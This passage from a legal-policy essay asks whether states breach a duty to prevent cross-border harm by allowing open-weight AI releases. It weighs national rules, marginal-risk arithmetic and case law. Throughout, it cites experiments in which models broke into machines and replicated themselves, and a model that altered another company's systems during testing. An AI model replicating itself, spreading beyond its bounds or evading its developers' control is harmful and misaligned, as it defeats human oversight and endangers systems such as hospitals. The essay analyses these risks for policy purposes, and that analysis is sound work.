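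| From May 2026 | Some models could break into weakly protected machines and copy themselves there | Have independent experts test capable models before publication, with refusals removed and a strong harness |

Some governments knew more than the table suggests. Britain's AI Security Institute had seen models' success rates on its own replication tests rise steeply by 2025, so at the start of 2026 Britain could hardly have claimed not to know that models were getting better at replicating themselves.

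Nobody could expect a state with no law on open weights to pass one within weeks of the Palisade experiment, because legislation takes time and a hasty law might do more harm than good. After a year or two, the lack of a law would be much harder to excuse. The *Alabama* tribunal expected a state to amend inadequate laws, and the International Court of Justice now counts failure to legislate as one way a state can fall short of its duty. Until it has a law, a government may also find other powers to use, as the United States did with its order to Anthropic in June 2026.

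**An unused power.** State A is in a much worse position if its developer published the weights in July 2026. By then the research was public, the regulator had the power to demand a review, and the developer had a test result it could have shown the regulator. In Pulp Mills the Court required vigilance in enforcing rules as well as in making them. If the duty applies at all, State A very probably breached it by not even asking for the results. If the developer had published in early 2024, State A could have defended the same inaction fairly easily. Whether a review would have prevented the harm to the hospitals is a separate question of causation.

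If a state approved the release after a review, a court would look at the quality of that review. In 2025 a reviewer could reasonably have run tests of separate abilities, like those in RepliBench, and approved a model that did badly on them. By the autumn of 2026 that would no longer have been enough. A reviewer who used a basic harness and left the model's refusals in place would have been ignoring published evidence that both can make a model look safer than it is. If the reviewers instead tested the model thoroughly, found that it spread only along a prepared route, and considered a hosted release before approving publication, the state would have a good defence even if the model later proved dangerous.

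**Promotion.** A government that funds open releases has more influence over them and should probably take more care. Besson lists control over the source of the risk among the factors that affect the standard, and a government that pays for a model can require testing in return. The Inter-American Court wants states to attach similar conditions to public finance for activities that produce greenhouse gases. A government that only praised open release in general terms is harder to fault, especially if it did so early. The Paris declaration, for instance, dates from February 2025, when the evidence on replication was still limited. But a government that was still funding the release of highly capable models in late 2026, without asking whether they could replicate, would be in much the same position as State A.

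## What do governments require of open-weight developers today?

If hardly any other governments test open-weight models before publication, State A can argue that reasonable care does not require it to do so. At the end of 2026, the United States, the European Union and China all allow open-weight release. The EU and California make developers of the largest models assess the risks first, but the US federal government does not require any assessment. China may soon require licences for some releases.

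### The American review and its exemption

The first American attempt to control the export of model weights did not cover open-weight models, according to the law firm King & Spalding. The Biden administration issued the export rule in January 2025 for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A company would have needed a licence to send these models' weights to many countries, but not to publish the weights online. The Commerce Department reasoned that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

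The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 encourages developers to give the government early access to their models but does not require them to. Testing can last up to 30 days, and the order does not authorise a mandatory licence for publishing a model, according to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq. Vagle (2026) points out in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights are speech, so a mandatory scheme might face a constitutional challenge.

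On 4 August the White House described the resulting review to the leading AI companies. The review exempts open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reports in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that the review covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, though open models might have to undergo it later if their abilities increase sharply. These details come from people who knew of the plan. As of 10 September, the White House had not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

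The exemption fits badly with the law of prevention because it spares the models that nobody can recall after release, while the government reviews models that a developer could still withdraw. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) gives the example of Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and the exemption would spare that version from review for that reason alone.

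In the government's defence, a small team of testers could sensibly start with closed models because they are furthest ahead. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability. But with a lag that short, a hacking ability that worried the government in a closed model in August will probably be available in an open one by the following March.

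The United States also has the expertise to test open models. CAISI, its AI testing centre, has published five reports on Chinese models since January 2025. According to the Washington research institute CNAS (2026), a DeepSeek model never refused the testers' requests for help with hacking or online fraud. The centre could run similar tests on American models before their developers release them, so the government could hardly argue that it lacked the means.

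California requires more than the federal government does. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and has no exemption for open weights. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks, and a summary of its risk assessment whenever it releases a new model. Those risks include a model evading the control of its developer or user. But the developer assesses its own model, and no official has to approve the release. The law firm Pillsbury reports that New York has also passed laws on frontier models and that a draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws.

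International law treats the acts of a country's regional governments as acts of the country itself. The United States could therefore cite California's law as part of the care it has taken to prevent harm, at least for the developers the law covers.

### The July 2026 dispute

In July 2026 some American officials discussed banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, prompted the discussions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also raised the possibility of sanctions for distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

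Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, organised *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restrictions. The trade site PPC Land counts 77 organisations as signatories. They argued that open models spread the benefits of AI, strengthen competition and give defenders tools to match those of attackers. They also conceded that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Google and OpenAI joined a little late, leaving Anthropic as the only leading lab that declined to sign, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported.

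Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban. Anthropic calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and points out that banning American businesses from using them would not stop criminals. It wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with an exemption for weaker ones. Amodei thinks such tests would have to be global to work, which means China would have to take part.

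Critics suspected Anthropic of a commercial motive. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) noted that the company had never released an open-weight model, and argued that restrictions would push developers everywhere to build on non-American ones. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win rules that only it can easily meet. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open models would let other countries take the lead in them. The suspicion is reasonable, but it does not refute the proposal, since a test applied to open and closed models alike would burden Anthropic too.

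MacCarthy takes a position between the two camps. He calls banning all open models a terrible idea, but would outlaw individual models that fail a safety assessment. Some object that published weights will circulate anyway. He argues that most people get them from a hosting site or run them on rented servers, and that American law can reach many of the companies providing these services. Regulating those companies might keep ordinary businesses away from a dangerous model, but it would do much less to stop someone like the person in State B, who needs only one surviving copy.

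Washington did not impose the ban. By mid-October it had also not put any Chinese open-weight developer on its trade blacklist over distillation, and was relying on measures such as limits on government purchasing (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). A new export rule in November dealt with hardware, requiring overseas data centres that serve companies in China and some other countries to identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*).

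Even if the ban had gone ahead, it would have been weak evidence of what the duty of prevention requires. That duty falls on the state where the developer publishes, which for Kimi K3 is China. An American ban on using the model would have protected American interests, mostly commercial ones. How the United States treats its own developers is better evidence of the standard it accepts, and it has chosen not to review their open models.

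### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act exempts developers from some requirements if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information on its architecture and use. They don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and those based outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

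A developer loses these exemptions if its model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce these risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act's introductory recitals, which explain its purpose, list models "making copies of themselves" among such risks.

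The code of practice, published in July 2025, requires developers that sign it to always assess four risks, including loss of control, and lists self-replication as a possible source of that risk. They must also decide whether the risks are acceptable before putting a model on the market. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. Mistral signed, Meta refused, and no Chinese company was among the first signatories.

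No other major jurisdiction comes as close to the procedure that the International Law Commission's 2001 articles describe, but the EU's rules have a large gap. The most successful open-weight model in Palisade's replication experiment, Qwen3.6-27B, is probably too small for the presumption to apply. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token of text. If Alibaba trained the model on 36 trillion tokens, as it did the earlier Qwen3 series, the total comes to

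6 × 27 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 5.8 × 10^24 operations.

That is a little over half the EU's threshold and about a seventeenth of California's. The Commission can classify a model below the EU threshold as a systemic risk for its capabilities, but someone would first have to find out that it can replicate. A threshold based on tests of hacking and replication would suit this danger better than one based on training compute.

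The Act also requires developers to assess systemic risks "at Union level", whereas the Commission's articles require an assessment of harm to other countries. In practice the difference may be small, because a replicator that threatens hospitals in Lyon also threatens hospitals elsewhere. The Act's enforcement powers are a bigger weakness. From August 2026 the European Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That is a serious power over a hosted model, but for published weights the order would affect little beyond the developer's download page.

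### China's unsettled policy

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness". He also asked for AI to be secure and controllable, and ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing wants both openness and control and has not yet decided how to balance them. In Webster's view, some foreign observers read too much into the line on openness when they took it as full support for open weights.

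The first version of China's national AI safety framework, from 2024, warned that AI might one day acquire resources by itself and replicate itself. The 2025 version adds that flaws in an open model can spread to the systems people build on it, and that criminals can use open models to train harmful ones. But the framework is guidance and does not oblige developers to test a model for replication before publishing it.

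Webster also observes that the Chinese government could certainly stop a company from releasing weights. He concludes that officials did not regard the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Legally, China's permission therefore looks more like an unused power than a gap in the law. GLM-5.2 later spread across simulated household devices in Anthropic's experiment. Lawfare noted that its developer, Z.AI, published it on 13 June, the day after the American order that took two hosted Anthropic models offline.

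Beijing has since moved towards restriction. In July its Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, possibly even barring public release, according to CNAS (2026). On 16 October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The main targets are top-ranked foundation models and advanced agents (DIGITIMES, 2026). In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, CNAS called the draft a potential shift away from China's long support for open models.

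The draft would ban the export of some technologies, including the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data (Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026)). It would restrict the export of others. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves. The worm in the Toronto experiment comes close to fitting that description.

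The proposed controls are ambiguous about open weights. They would not apply to technology that is already public through an open-source release, and exports of open-source technology would get simplified licensing. Together, these provisions suggest that a developer might need a licence to publish a controlled model for the first time, after which anyone could pass it on freely. That would be a system of prior authorisation for the most capable models. On a looser reading, a company could avoid the controls by publishing. The consultation closed on 15 November. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that Z.AI made the weights of GLM-5.3 public during the consultation.

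The Chinese draft exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, so it restricts the transfer of a model but not its use as a hosted service. The American review, by contrast, covers closed models but not open ones. If the reason for extra care is that a release cannot be undone, the Chinese draft has the better scope, even though rivalry motivates it at least as much as safety does.

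| Jurisdiction | Position in late 2026 | Assessment before an open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | Voluntary review that reportedly exempts open models | Not required |
| California | Binding law for models above 10^26 operations | Large developers assess themselves and publish a summary |
| European Union | Binding law, with full duties presumed above 10^25 operations | Developers assess themselves and notify the Commission |
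| China | Draft export controls, with registration of some transfers in the meantime | Possibly a licence for some models, if the draft becomes law |

### Proposed red lines

Scientists have asked governments for a stricter rule. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, urging governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. The call lists autonomous self-replication as an example of what those limits might prohibit. The deadline is weeks away, and governments have not reached an agreement.

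Neither document binds a state, because no state issued either one. Read literally, the Beijing wording would also prohibit models that are already public, since several can copy themselves when told to. A government could reply that telling a model to replicate counts as human approval, but then the red line would not cover deliberate misuse.

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU recognised that severe risks could come from models able to evade human oversight, including by replicating without human approval. The United States and France joined the statement, but China did not. The statement creates no duty, but a government that joined it would struggle to argue later that this kind of harm was unforeseeable.

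In September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The channel could help a country like State C if it provided early warning of a replicator. But warning other countries is only one part of the duty of prevention, and neither government has publicly committed to testing open models before release.

### Does common practice set the standard of care?

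A state that permits open-weight release can make a respectable case that it meets its duty of prevention. The International Law Commission measures due diligence by the care generally considered appropriate to the risk. The United States and China, which host most of the leading open-weight developers and probably understand the technology better than any court, both permit the open-weight release of capable models. Their practice may carry extra weight, because in the North Sea Continental Shelf cases of 1969 the International Court of Justice gave special attention to the practice of states whose interests a rule particularly affects. Governments of states that could be harmed have complained about Chinese models as competitors and as products of distillation, but none has publicly accused China of breaching the duty of prevention by allowing their release.

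The same 1969 judgment is a problem for State A, because the Court required practice to be "extensive and virtually uniform" before it could form a new customary rule. Practice on open weights is neither extensive nor uniform. It ranges from an exemption in the United States to assessment duties in Europe, and it changed several times in 2026 alone. States without AI developers may suffer the harm and get few of the profits, so they have at least as good a claim to be specially affected as the states that host developers.

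The reasons for inaction matter too. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, France pointed out that states had rarely prosecuted foreign sailors after collisions at sea. The Permanent Court of International Justice answered that this restraint would show a legal rule only if the states had felt legally obliged to hold back. By the same reasoning, a government that leaves open models alone to help its companies compete expresses no view about what it owes other states. Silence from states that might be harmed is also weak evidence while no replicator has hurt anyone.

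National courts have long faced the same problem in negligence cases. In 1928 two tugs lost their barges in a storm off the American coast after their crews missed the weather warnings because the tugs had no working radios. The owners argued that hardly any tug company supplied radios. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) Judge Learned Hand still held them liable, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. He accepted that common practice is usually a fair guide to reasonable care, but said that courts must make the final decision.

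An international court has good reason to follow Hand. States that compete to host AI companies all gain by demanding little, while much of the harm may fall on countries outside the competition. If their common practice set the standard, they could abolish the duty by all neglecting it. In its 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice did not judge states by their average effort, and it held that a state can be responsible for its own failure even when many others have contributed to the damage. But the Court had climate treaties to rely on in that opinion. A court that went far beyond what any state requires of AI developers would be making policy, and the governments concerned might well ignore it.

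How much common practice helps State A depends on what State C says State A should have done. If State C argues that State A should have banned the release, State A can answer that none of the main jurisdictions has such a ban, and that even Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in one, does not ask for it. That answer seems strong, but it is much weaker if the complaint is that State A never asked for the developer's test results. Europe and California already require large developers to assess their models, and Mistral signed the EU's code and continued to publish open weights, so the precaution is plainly practicable. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for open release, so State A has some room to argue about how thorough a test had to be, but it would struggle to justify requiring no test at all.

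Timing also weakens the defence. Most of the practice that State A could cite, including the January 2025 export rule, dates from before anyone had shown an open-weight model breaking into a machine and copying itself there. The American exemption of August 2026 came three months after the Palisade experiment showed this, so the United States would find it harder to explain than its earlier inaction. A state that copied the exemption in 2027 without examining the evidence itself would be in an even weaker position.

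## Does a release breach the duty if it adds little to existing risk?

Whatever other governments require, State A could also argue in its defence that the release made hardly any difference, because the person in State B would otherwise have downloaded a similar model from somebody else. Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the risk a release adds to what would exist without it. If that is close to zero, it seems odd to say that a careful state would have stopped the release.

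### What a refusal prevents and what it costs

Comparable models are often public already, or soon will be, and State A's regulator has no power over developers abroad. The Next Web argues that restricting a category of capable models takes them away only from people who follow the rules. It adds that Anthropic made a similar argument in June 2026, objecting that other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already had the ability that worried the government.

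Refusing to permit a release also has drawbacks, including for research. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that several kinds of AI safety research require the weights. Companies also regularly retire their hosted models, after which nobody can repeat experiments that used them. However, a researcher who wants to trace a model's bias to its source also needs the training data, which most open-weight developers keep private.

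The benefit to defenders is more disputed. Nvidia and other companies argued in their open letter that open models help defenders keep up with attackers, and warned that relying on a few hosted models creates single points of failure. In Anthropic's reply, Dario Amodei thought broad access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. His example was biology, where an AI model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The imbalance may be smaller for replicators, because a defender can often fix a known software flaw in a day, although many organisations take months.

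Open weights also keep prices down. Axios reports that Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Kapoor and colleagues expect open weights to increase competition among companies that build on models, but not among the few that make the chips.

For many governments, the most important benefit of open-weight release is probably independence. When Anthropic shut down two hosted models in June 2026 on American orders, customers in every other country lost them too. A company that had downloaded an open-weight model would have kept it.

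### Six steps and a subtraction

Kapoor and colleagues adapted a method from computer security to judge whether open weights make a particular kind of misuse more likely. It has six steps, and an analyst could apply them to State A's model roughly as follows:

| Step | For State A's model |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Someone with rented hardware builds a harness and launches a replicator |
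| 2. Estimate the existing risk | Ordinary worms already disrupt hospitals, as WannaCry did in 2017 |
| 3. Describe existing defences | Patching, network monitoring and backups, which many hospitals do badly |
| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | Open-weight models have replicated in laboratories, but no one has confirmed a case outside |
| 5. Consider new defences | Cloud providers can cut off rented machines, but not infected office servers |
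| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | Nobody knows how a replicator would fare against active defenders, or when a rival would publish |

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that the studies did not show that open models had increased the risk, not that the studies were wrong. In their own analysis, they judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people and low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities.

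The cyber finding dates from February 2024 and depends on defenders keeping the better tools and on more capable models not greatly shifting the balance towards attackers. The worm experiments of 2026 cast doubt on this. Kapoor and colleagues also treated malware as a separate threat that needed its own analysis, so their low estimate did not cover replicators. They left out scenarios in which AI escapes human control, such as a model replicating unprompted, but that exclusion does not cover a model that a person launches deliberately. They say their method is not enough on its own to decide whether to release a model, because it does not weigh the risk against the benefits.

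In numbers, the marginal risk is a simple subtraction:

marginal risk = probability of harm with the release − probability of harm without it.

The second term is hard to estimate because it requires guessing what everyone else would have done if the developer had kept the weights private.

### How far open models trail hosted ones

That guess depends partly on how quickly open-weight developers catch up with the leading developers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the gap in cyber ability at four to seven months in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the gap was six to ten months for most of 2025.

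The two ends of the range come from different tests of GLM-5.2, then the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks. On 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw or reverse-engineering a program, it did about as well as the best hosted models released four months earlier. AISI also tested models on simulated networks without active defenders, where they have to plan and carry out a long attack by themselves. In one such attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has only a few such networks. The result also doesn't show whether a model that got stuck lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

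The open-weight models were also cheaper. One long run on a network cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The lower cost helps attackers as much as it helps small companies testing their own defences.

The gap may not stay this short. In April 2026 two hosted models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI's estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will match them as quickly. According to Aspen Digital, a joint British and American test found Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 but well below the newest hosted models. For AI abilities in general, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses other organisations' data to put the gap at four to eight months.

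AISI warns against drawing conclusions from its cyber results about other abilities, which would include replication. The results are still some evidence about replication, because breaking into a machine is part of it. But in Palisade's experiment most failures came after the break-in, and AISI did not test those later steps. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow tasks, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of the Palisade runs it did not refuse. Nobody has published a test of whether GLM-5.2 would succeed at a similar rate.

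Using the gap in State A's defence has a more basic problem. The gap is between open and hosted models, and a hosted model is a poor substitute for someone building a replicator. State A needs to know how soon another open-weight model would have been able to do the same thing. The AISI estimate does support a rougher conclusion. Once a hosted model has an ability, several open-weight developers will probably be close to matching it within a year, so one state's refusal to permit a release is likely to delay the ability's spread to open models by months rather than decades.

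### A rival five months behind

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a serious replicator incident is 4% a year, and that publishing State A's model raises it to 6%. A developer in another country will publish an equivalent model five months later, whatever State A does. A refusal would therefore keep the risk 2 percentage points lower for five months of the year:

(6% − 4%) × 5/12 ≈ 0.83 percentage points.

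If an incident would do $10 billion of harm, the release adds about $83 million of expected harm. That is less than half the $200 million it would add in a year with no rival, but probably still far more than a few weeks' testing would cost.

The calculation leaves out what defenders could do with five extra months. AISI describes the gap between hosted and open models as time to prepare. If better patching meant the rival's model added only 1.5 points to the yearly risk when it arrived, the delay would also lower the yearly risk by 0.5 points for the remaining seven months, a further reduction of about 0.29 points, or $29 million.

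The rival's model also reduces the benefits of the release, which people who make the marginal-risk argument tend to overlook. If an equivalent model is coming in five months, a refusal deprives researchers and small companies of only five months' use. State A cannot fairly weigh five months of harm against an unlimited period of benefit. Some benefits depend on who publishes, such as the developer's own reputation and sales, or the skills a country gains by training its own models. Independence from foreign suppliers depends less on who publishes, because a foreign company cannot withdraw published weights either.

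Suppose ten such releases follow one another, each of a more capable model than the last and each with a rival five months behind. Each release looks minor on its own, but together they add about 8 percentage points, or some $830 million of expected harm.

Even the total understates the change, because nobody can recall the weights. If each new model permanently raises the yearly risk by 2 points, the risk climbs from 4% to about 24% by the end of the series. Each developer counts only the risk from its own five months and attributes the rest to the rival, but the rival can respond that the first developer had already published, so most of the increase is attributed to nobody.

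### The choice of baseline

The result for a single release also changes completely with the world chosen for comparison, which is known as the baseline:

| The world without the release | Added risk in the first year | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| An equivalent open-weight model is already public | None | None |
| A rival publishes one in five months | 0.83 points | $83 million |
| A rival has an even chance of publishing in five months, and otherwise nobody does that year | 1.42 points | $142 million |
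| Nobody else publishes one that year | 2 points | $200 million |
| No capable open-weight models exist, and the yearly risk is 1% | 5 points | $500 million |

The last row is an unfair measure of one release because it attributes the risk from other developers' models to State A's developer. But it may be the right measure of a policy, because a government usually sets a rule for all the developers on its territory and for their later models. If State A defends a general policy of not asking developers questions, it should compare that policy with a different policy, not with the absence of one model.

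The middle rows depend on a forecast of the rival's behaviour, which State A's own decision may affect. A rival that learns from the published model, or trains its own model on that model's answers, would take longer without the release. A rival's government may also be more willing to allow publication once State A has done so. In both cases the release partly causes the five-month interval that is supposed to excuse it.

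Kapoor and colleagues also suggest comparing an open release with a more restricted release of the same model. For State A, the restricted release would be a hosted service, which keeps many of the benefits and lets the developer respond to misuse. They warn against assuming that the hosted version is safe, since users get round its safeguards too.

### The Genocide judgment

A low marginal risk could mean that State A did not breach its duty, or that it did but owes no compensation. The leading case on duties to prevent harm treats these as separate questions.

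In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. The International Court of Justice (2007) held that Serbia had not committed the genocide but had breached its duty to prevent it, because it had influence over the people responsible and did nothing. The Court said that a state can breach this duty even if it proves that its best efforts would have failed (para. 430). A state has to use the means reasonably available to it that might help, and several states acting together might succeed where one would not.

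That reasoning answers State A's claim that a rival would soon have published anyway well. Only a few countries have developers capable of producing a leading open-weight model. If each required serious tests, together they could delay a dangerous release for a long time, even though none could do so alone. A state that cites the others' inaction in its defence is relying on the problem that the Court's reasoning addresses.

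Paragraph 430 helps State C less if an equivalent model was already public. The Court was concerned with measures that might have contributed to preventing the harm. Once an attacker can download one suitable model, withholding a second may contribute nothing, and states cannot recall the first even by acting together. State A would then be arguing that there was nothing left to prevent, rather than that its efforts might have been too weak.

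The judgment has other limits as a precedent. The Court declined to lay down general law on prevention, and it found a breach only because Serbia's failure was manifest. Genocide is also far graver than most cyberattacks. Still, the reasoning in paragraph 430 follows from the nature of a duty of effort. If a state does not have to guarantee success, it would be strange to excuse it from trying because success was unlikely.

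The Court did consider the likely outcome when it decided on compensation. It refused compensation because it could not be sufficiently certain that Serbia could have averted the genocide by doing its duty. State A's argument about substitutes could likewise leave State C with a declaration that State A broke the law but no payment for its hospitals.

### A small share of a large problem

The Netherlands made a related argument when the environmental foundation Urgenda sued it over climate change. It argued that Dutch emissions were a very small share of the world's, so cutting them further would have no measurable effect. The Dutch Supreme Court (2019) rejected this argument, often called the "drop in the ocean" defence, and upheld an order to reduce emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020.

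The court gave two main reasons. First, each country is responsible for its own part, in line with the principle that states must not harm each other. Otherwise, any country could avoid responsibility by pointing to the others. Second, people can emit only a limited amount of carbon dioxide before warming becomes dangerous. Every reduction leaves more of this carbon budget, so none is negligible.

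State C could use the argument about escape almost unchanged. The argument about the budget fits AI models poorly, because an extra tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet whatever other countries emit, whereas an attacker needs only one model. Ten equivalent models are not ten times as dangerous as one, although having a choice might help an attacker somewhat. The International Law Commission's example of several states polluting one river, which the Dutch court quoted, is a weak analogy for the same reason.

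In the same case, the Dutch government warned that stricter rules would drive companies to countries with laxer ones. The appeal court dismissed this argument because the government had not shown that it would happen. State A should likewise have to produce evidence about its rival, such as an announced release date or a record of matching similar models within months, rather than rely on a general belief that somebody would have published.

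### Shell and the other sellers

State A's best judicial support comes from a case against a company. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut its carbon emissions by 45% by 2030. The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) overturned the order, mainly because it found no scientific agreement on how much any one company should cut. It also held that the order would not reduce emissions from customers burning Shell's products, which were the largest category.

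About two-thirds of those emissions came from oil and gas that other companies had produced and Shell resold. Shell could therefore have complied by reselling less, but other traders would have sold the same fuel to the same customers. Shell's expert pointed to Enron, a large energy trader that went bankrupt in 2001. The bankruptcy affected the oil spot market for only a few months, which suggested that other traders had taken over Enron's business.

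The court did not accept substitution as a general excuse. It agreed with the Urgenda judgment that every reduction helps, but said this was not necessarily true of an order that one company could meet by withdrawing from a chain of sales. Others find it harder to make up for a cut in production than for a withdrawal from sales, and a limit covering a whole region differs from a limit on one company. The campaigners had cited research which found that if the United States stopped issuing new extraction licences, world consumption would fall by 0.2 to 0.6 units for every unit of lost American production. Other producers would therefore replace 40% to 80% of the lost production.

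A website that offers a copy of weights already available elsewhere resembles Shell the reseller. A developer that publishes a new model is more like a producer, and State A, which can set rules for every developer on its territory, is more like the region. But substitution can be more complete with weights than with oil, because an existing open-weight model can serve any number of additional users at once, while an oil producer needs time and money to pump an extra barrel.

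The court in the Shell case was also answering a different legal question, which was whether the campaigners had something to gain from the order they sought, as Dutch law requires. It decided that they did not. State C wants a ruling on whether State A took enough care in the past, rather than an order stopping a future release, and the Genocide judgment addressed a question much closer to that one.

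### Rulings since 2024

The Shell judgment is not final. AFP's *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026) reports on a hearing in May 2026, and Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) forecasts a decision in the second or third quarter of 2027. If the Supreme Court rejects the reasoning on substitution, State A will lose its best authority.

Other courts have recently taken a broad view of what producers and governments must take into account. On 25 June 2026 a Paris court ruled that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions from customers burning its oil and gas (discussed in Sarliève 2026, *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*). On 13 November Norway's highest court invalidated the government's approvals of the Breidablikk, Tyrving and Yggdrasil North Sea developments.

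The Norwegian case bears directly on the choice of baseline. The Norwegian Supreme Court's summary of the judgment, *Godkjenning av planer for utbygging og drift av petroleumsforekomster kjent ugyldig* (2026), explains that the government had assessed the emissions from producing the oil and gas but not those from burning it. The judges held unanimously that EU law on environmental assessment required both. By six votes to five, they also held that an assessment must consider a project's combustion emissions together with the total from other existing and approved projects on the Norwegian continental shelf. Green (2026), in *Two-And-A-Half Steps Forward and Two Steps Back*, sees both advances and setbacks in what the court required of such assessments.

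If the majority's rule applied to AI, State A's regulator would have to assess a new model together with the open-weight models it had already allowed. That would reveal the combined risk in the ten-release example, where no single decision looks serious. But it is a rule of European environmental procedure, adopted by a divided court, and it requires the government only to assess a project's cumulative effects. The government may still approve the project.

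### The first release and the later ones

The defence is weakest for the first state to let a new capability become public. With no equivalent available, the state can rely only on a forecast that rivals will catch up, and its own release may help them do so. That release also becomes part of the existing risk against which every later state measures its own, so the next release appears to add little. If the developer's tests show that its model can do something no open-weight model has done, such as getting past active defenders, a reasonable regulator should assume that the release adds substantial risk until someone shows otherwise.

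A state that permits the release of an equivalent model a year later has a much better case, but similar scores on general tests do not establish that two models are equivalent. If one has the same skills as the other but runs on one processor instead of eight, it could spread to many more machines, which might make its replication considerably more dangerous. For a later release, testing how dangerous the model can be made and comparing the result with models already available, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, might be all the care the duty requires.

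However, small improvements need monitoring because they add up. If each new model is 10% better at replicating than the last, none adds much to what is already public, but the ability nearly doubles in seven releases. A regulator could account for this buildup by comparing every new model with the ones that were public on a fixed date, and changing that date only after a review.

As research accumulates and more models are released, State A finds it harder to plead ignorance of the danger but easier to point to comparable models that are already public. Both defences might fail if its developer was the first to reach a new level of capability after research had made the danger plain.

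In State A's case, much depends on when its developer released the model. If that was in July 2026, Qwen3.6-27B was already public and had succeeded in 33% of its runs in Palisade's similar test. There were too few runs to distinguish that rate from the 30% that State A's model achieved. State A could therefore argue quite convincingly that banning the release would have left the attacker with an equally useful model. It would have a harder time explaining why its regulator never asked for the test result, since the regulator would have acted the same way if the model had succeeded in 90% of its runs.

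## Does freedom of expression protect the publication of weights?

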